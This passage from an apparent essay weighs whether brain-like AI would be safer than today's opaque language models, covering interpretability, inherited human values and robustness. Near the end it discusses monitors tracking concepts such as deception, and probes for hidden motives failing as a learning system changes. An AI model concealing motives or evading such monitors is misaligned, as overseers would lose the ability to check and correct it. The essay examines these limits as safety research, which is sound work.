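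Marblestone writes that Byrnes's theory is not fully worked out, that testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects, and that even a perfect account of how human brains are steered might not apply to a superintelligence. One of his suggestions is to compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, an experiment that would not require decoding the cortex.

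### Opacity has not held back capability

Engineers built today's leading AI systems without knowing how the trained systems would work. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 before anyone had traced how. This might seem to show that engineers can build a brain-like AI without understanding the brain.

This inference is sound for learning rules and architecture, but much weaker for wiring and representations. Training works without anyone understanding the network because the program measures the error and corrects the weights, whatever they represent. Someone who copies a brain can't make such corrections unless they can measure how the copy differs from the original in the ways that matter. Training did reduce an error in Jadhav's tokenizer, but the error was in matching the monkey's neurons, and reducing it made the tokenizer worse at its original task.

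The success of opaque systems also weakens the reason for copying brains. *Position Paper* (2025) observes that large language models come from a statistical tradition rather than a biological one, and that their reasoning has improved as they have grown. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* describes the transformer as very unlike a brain, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time.

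Zador (2019) made the best argument on the other side in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*. A plane is faster than a bird and carries far more, but it can't dive into water for a fish or swoop silently onto a mouse. Zador argued that people want an intelligent machine to match human abilities so closely that only one with a brain-like structure could do it. Language models have since acquired many abilities that would have seemed to require such a structure, so the argument is now more convincing for physical skill and for learning from little data than for intelligence in general.

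Byrnes thinks the success of language models is misleading. He argues that they get most of their abilities by imitating people, and that they still fall far short of founding a company and running it for years without human help. He expects brain-like AI to do such things because brains do. Marblestone acknowledges that if Byrnes is wrong and language models keep improving until they can do such things too, Byrnes's theory of the brain will have much less to offer AI safety.

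### What is left of the safety advantage

Supporters of brain-like AI hope that it would be safer because people could understand it, because it would have human values, or because it would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Mineault and colleagues assess eight proposals for using neuroscience in this way:

- model the senses closely enough to copy their robustness
- simulate an animal's brain and body from recordings of its activity and behaviour
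- simulate a brain in biophysical detail
- scale up models from cognitive science
- train AI on brain data
- repeat the stages through which evolution shaped social behaviour
- infer the brain's reward and loss functions
- use the methods of neuroscience to interpret AI

Opacity most weakens the hope that a brain-like AI would be easier to understand. *The coming decade of digital brain research* predicts that using the brain's mechanisms will be essential for making AI explainable and reliable. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives a reason to expect the opposite in *Neuroscience is pre-paradigmatic. Consciousness is why* (2024). He argues that if even small artificial networks are black boxes to the people who built them and can inspect everything in them, then brains, which are larger, messier and harder to observe, should be at least as opaque.

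Hoel's comparison is right about access but less certain about structure. Researchers have since explained parts of several trained networks, so "black box" is too strong, and they have used the fly's wiring to help identify the neurons that carry the signal from sugar to muscle. Brains may have regularities that make them easier to explain than a trained network of the same size. But nobody has shown this for a mammal's cortex, and until someone does, copying the brain gives us no reason to expect an AI that people can understand.

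The hope that brain-like AI will share human values depends on copying the right parts of the brain. Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI as less safe than either a whole brain emulation or an AI designed from scratch, as Daniel Eth recounts in a paper comparing the three. LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI* explains that builders need to understand the parts they copy only well enough to simulate them. The result would lack both an emulation's faithful copy of human values and the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might allow. For example, a machine might have the cortex's ability to learn but no human social drives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warned more broadly in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Engineers who recognise familiar parts of the brain in a machine might be especially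 likely to make this mistake.

Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI against a cleanly designed AI whose builders might be able to prove things about it. Engineers have not built such a system, and the leading systems today are trained networks that are also opaque. A brain-like AI may be no harder to understand than these networks, so although it has lost much of its supposed advantage, it is not clearly worse.

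An emulation could in principle be safe even if it were opaque, because people have long experience of human behaviour. That depends on the copy being accurate, and Bostrom expected less accurate copies to come first. Emulations might also build other kinds of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of one of his chapters, says that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first arrival of advanced AI, but that the overall effect is unclear if a second transition, to those other kinds of AI, follows.

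Mineault and colleagues recommend copying useful human properties, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, and leaving out the known faults. That is sensible for properties that researchers can isolate. But cooperation within a group and hostility to outsiders may depend on some of the same circuits, just as every game on the 6502 chip used the same adders. Engineers would need to know how the circuits produce each behavior to copy one without the other, and they do not yet know this.

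Another response is to build the machine first and use interpretability methods to check what it has learned. Byrnes supports such research but doubts that it can carry most of the weight, for four reasons:

1. Some of what a brain-like AI learns may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson persuasive.
2. Even if researchers could explain each entry in the world-model, there would be millions. At an hour each, a million entries would take one person about 500 years of full-time work.
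3. The machine would keep learning, so its concepts and desires would change after researchers had checked them.
4. A company that kept pausing its machine for inspection would lose to a less careful competitor.

The number of entries now seems less daunting, because natural language autoencoders can already describe a model's activity automatically, though not always correctly, and a monitor may need to track only a few concepts, such as deception.

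Continual learning is a more serious problem, because a probe that works today may fail once the patterns it relies on have changed. Hoel cites a finding that about 7% of the contact points between neurons in the macaque visual cortex are replaced every week. If all were equally likely to be replaced, fewer than half of the original ones would remain after ten weeks. Brains keep working despite such changes, presumably because the neurons that receive the signals adapt too. Engineers could also retrain their probes, but they would need reliable examples of what they were trying to detect, and examples of hidden motives are hard to get.

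A brain-like AI that was easier to interpret than a language model would at least make the first two of the four problems smaller, so Byrnes goes too far when he adds that this wouldn't matter because all four would remain. Easier interpretation would do little about learning or competition, though, which is why he puts more weight on getting the reward function right.

The robustness argument for brain-like AI depends least on understanding how brains and networks work. Engineers can train one network to match a monkey's visual cortex and another to match a shuffled target, then count how often each misclassifies altered images. If matching the cortex helps, they can use it without knowing why, though they would know only that it helps against the alterations they tried.
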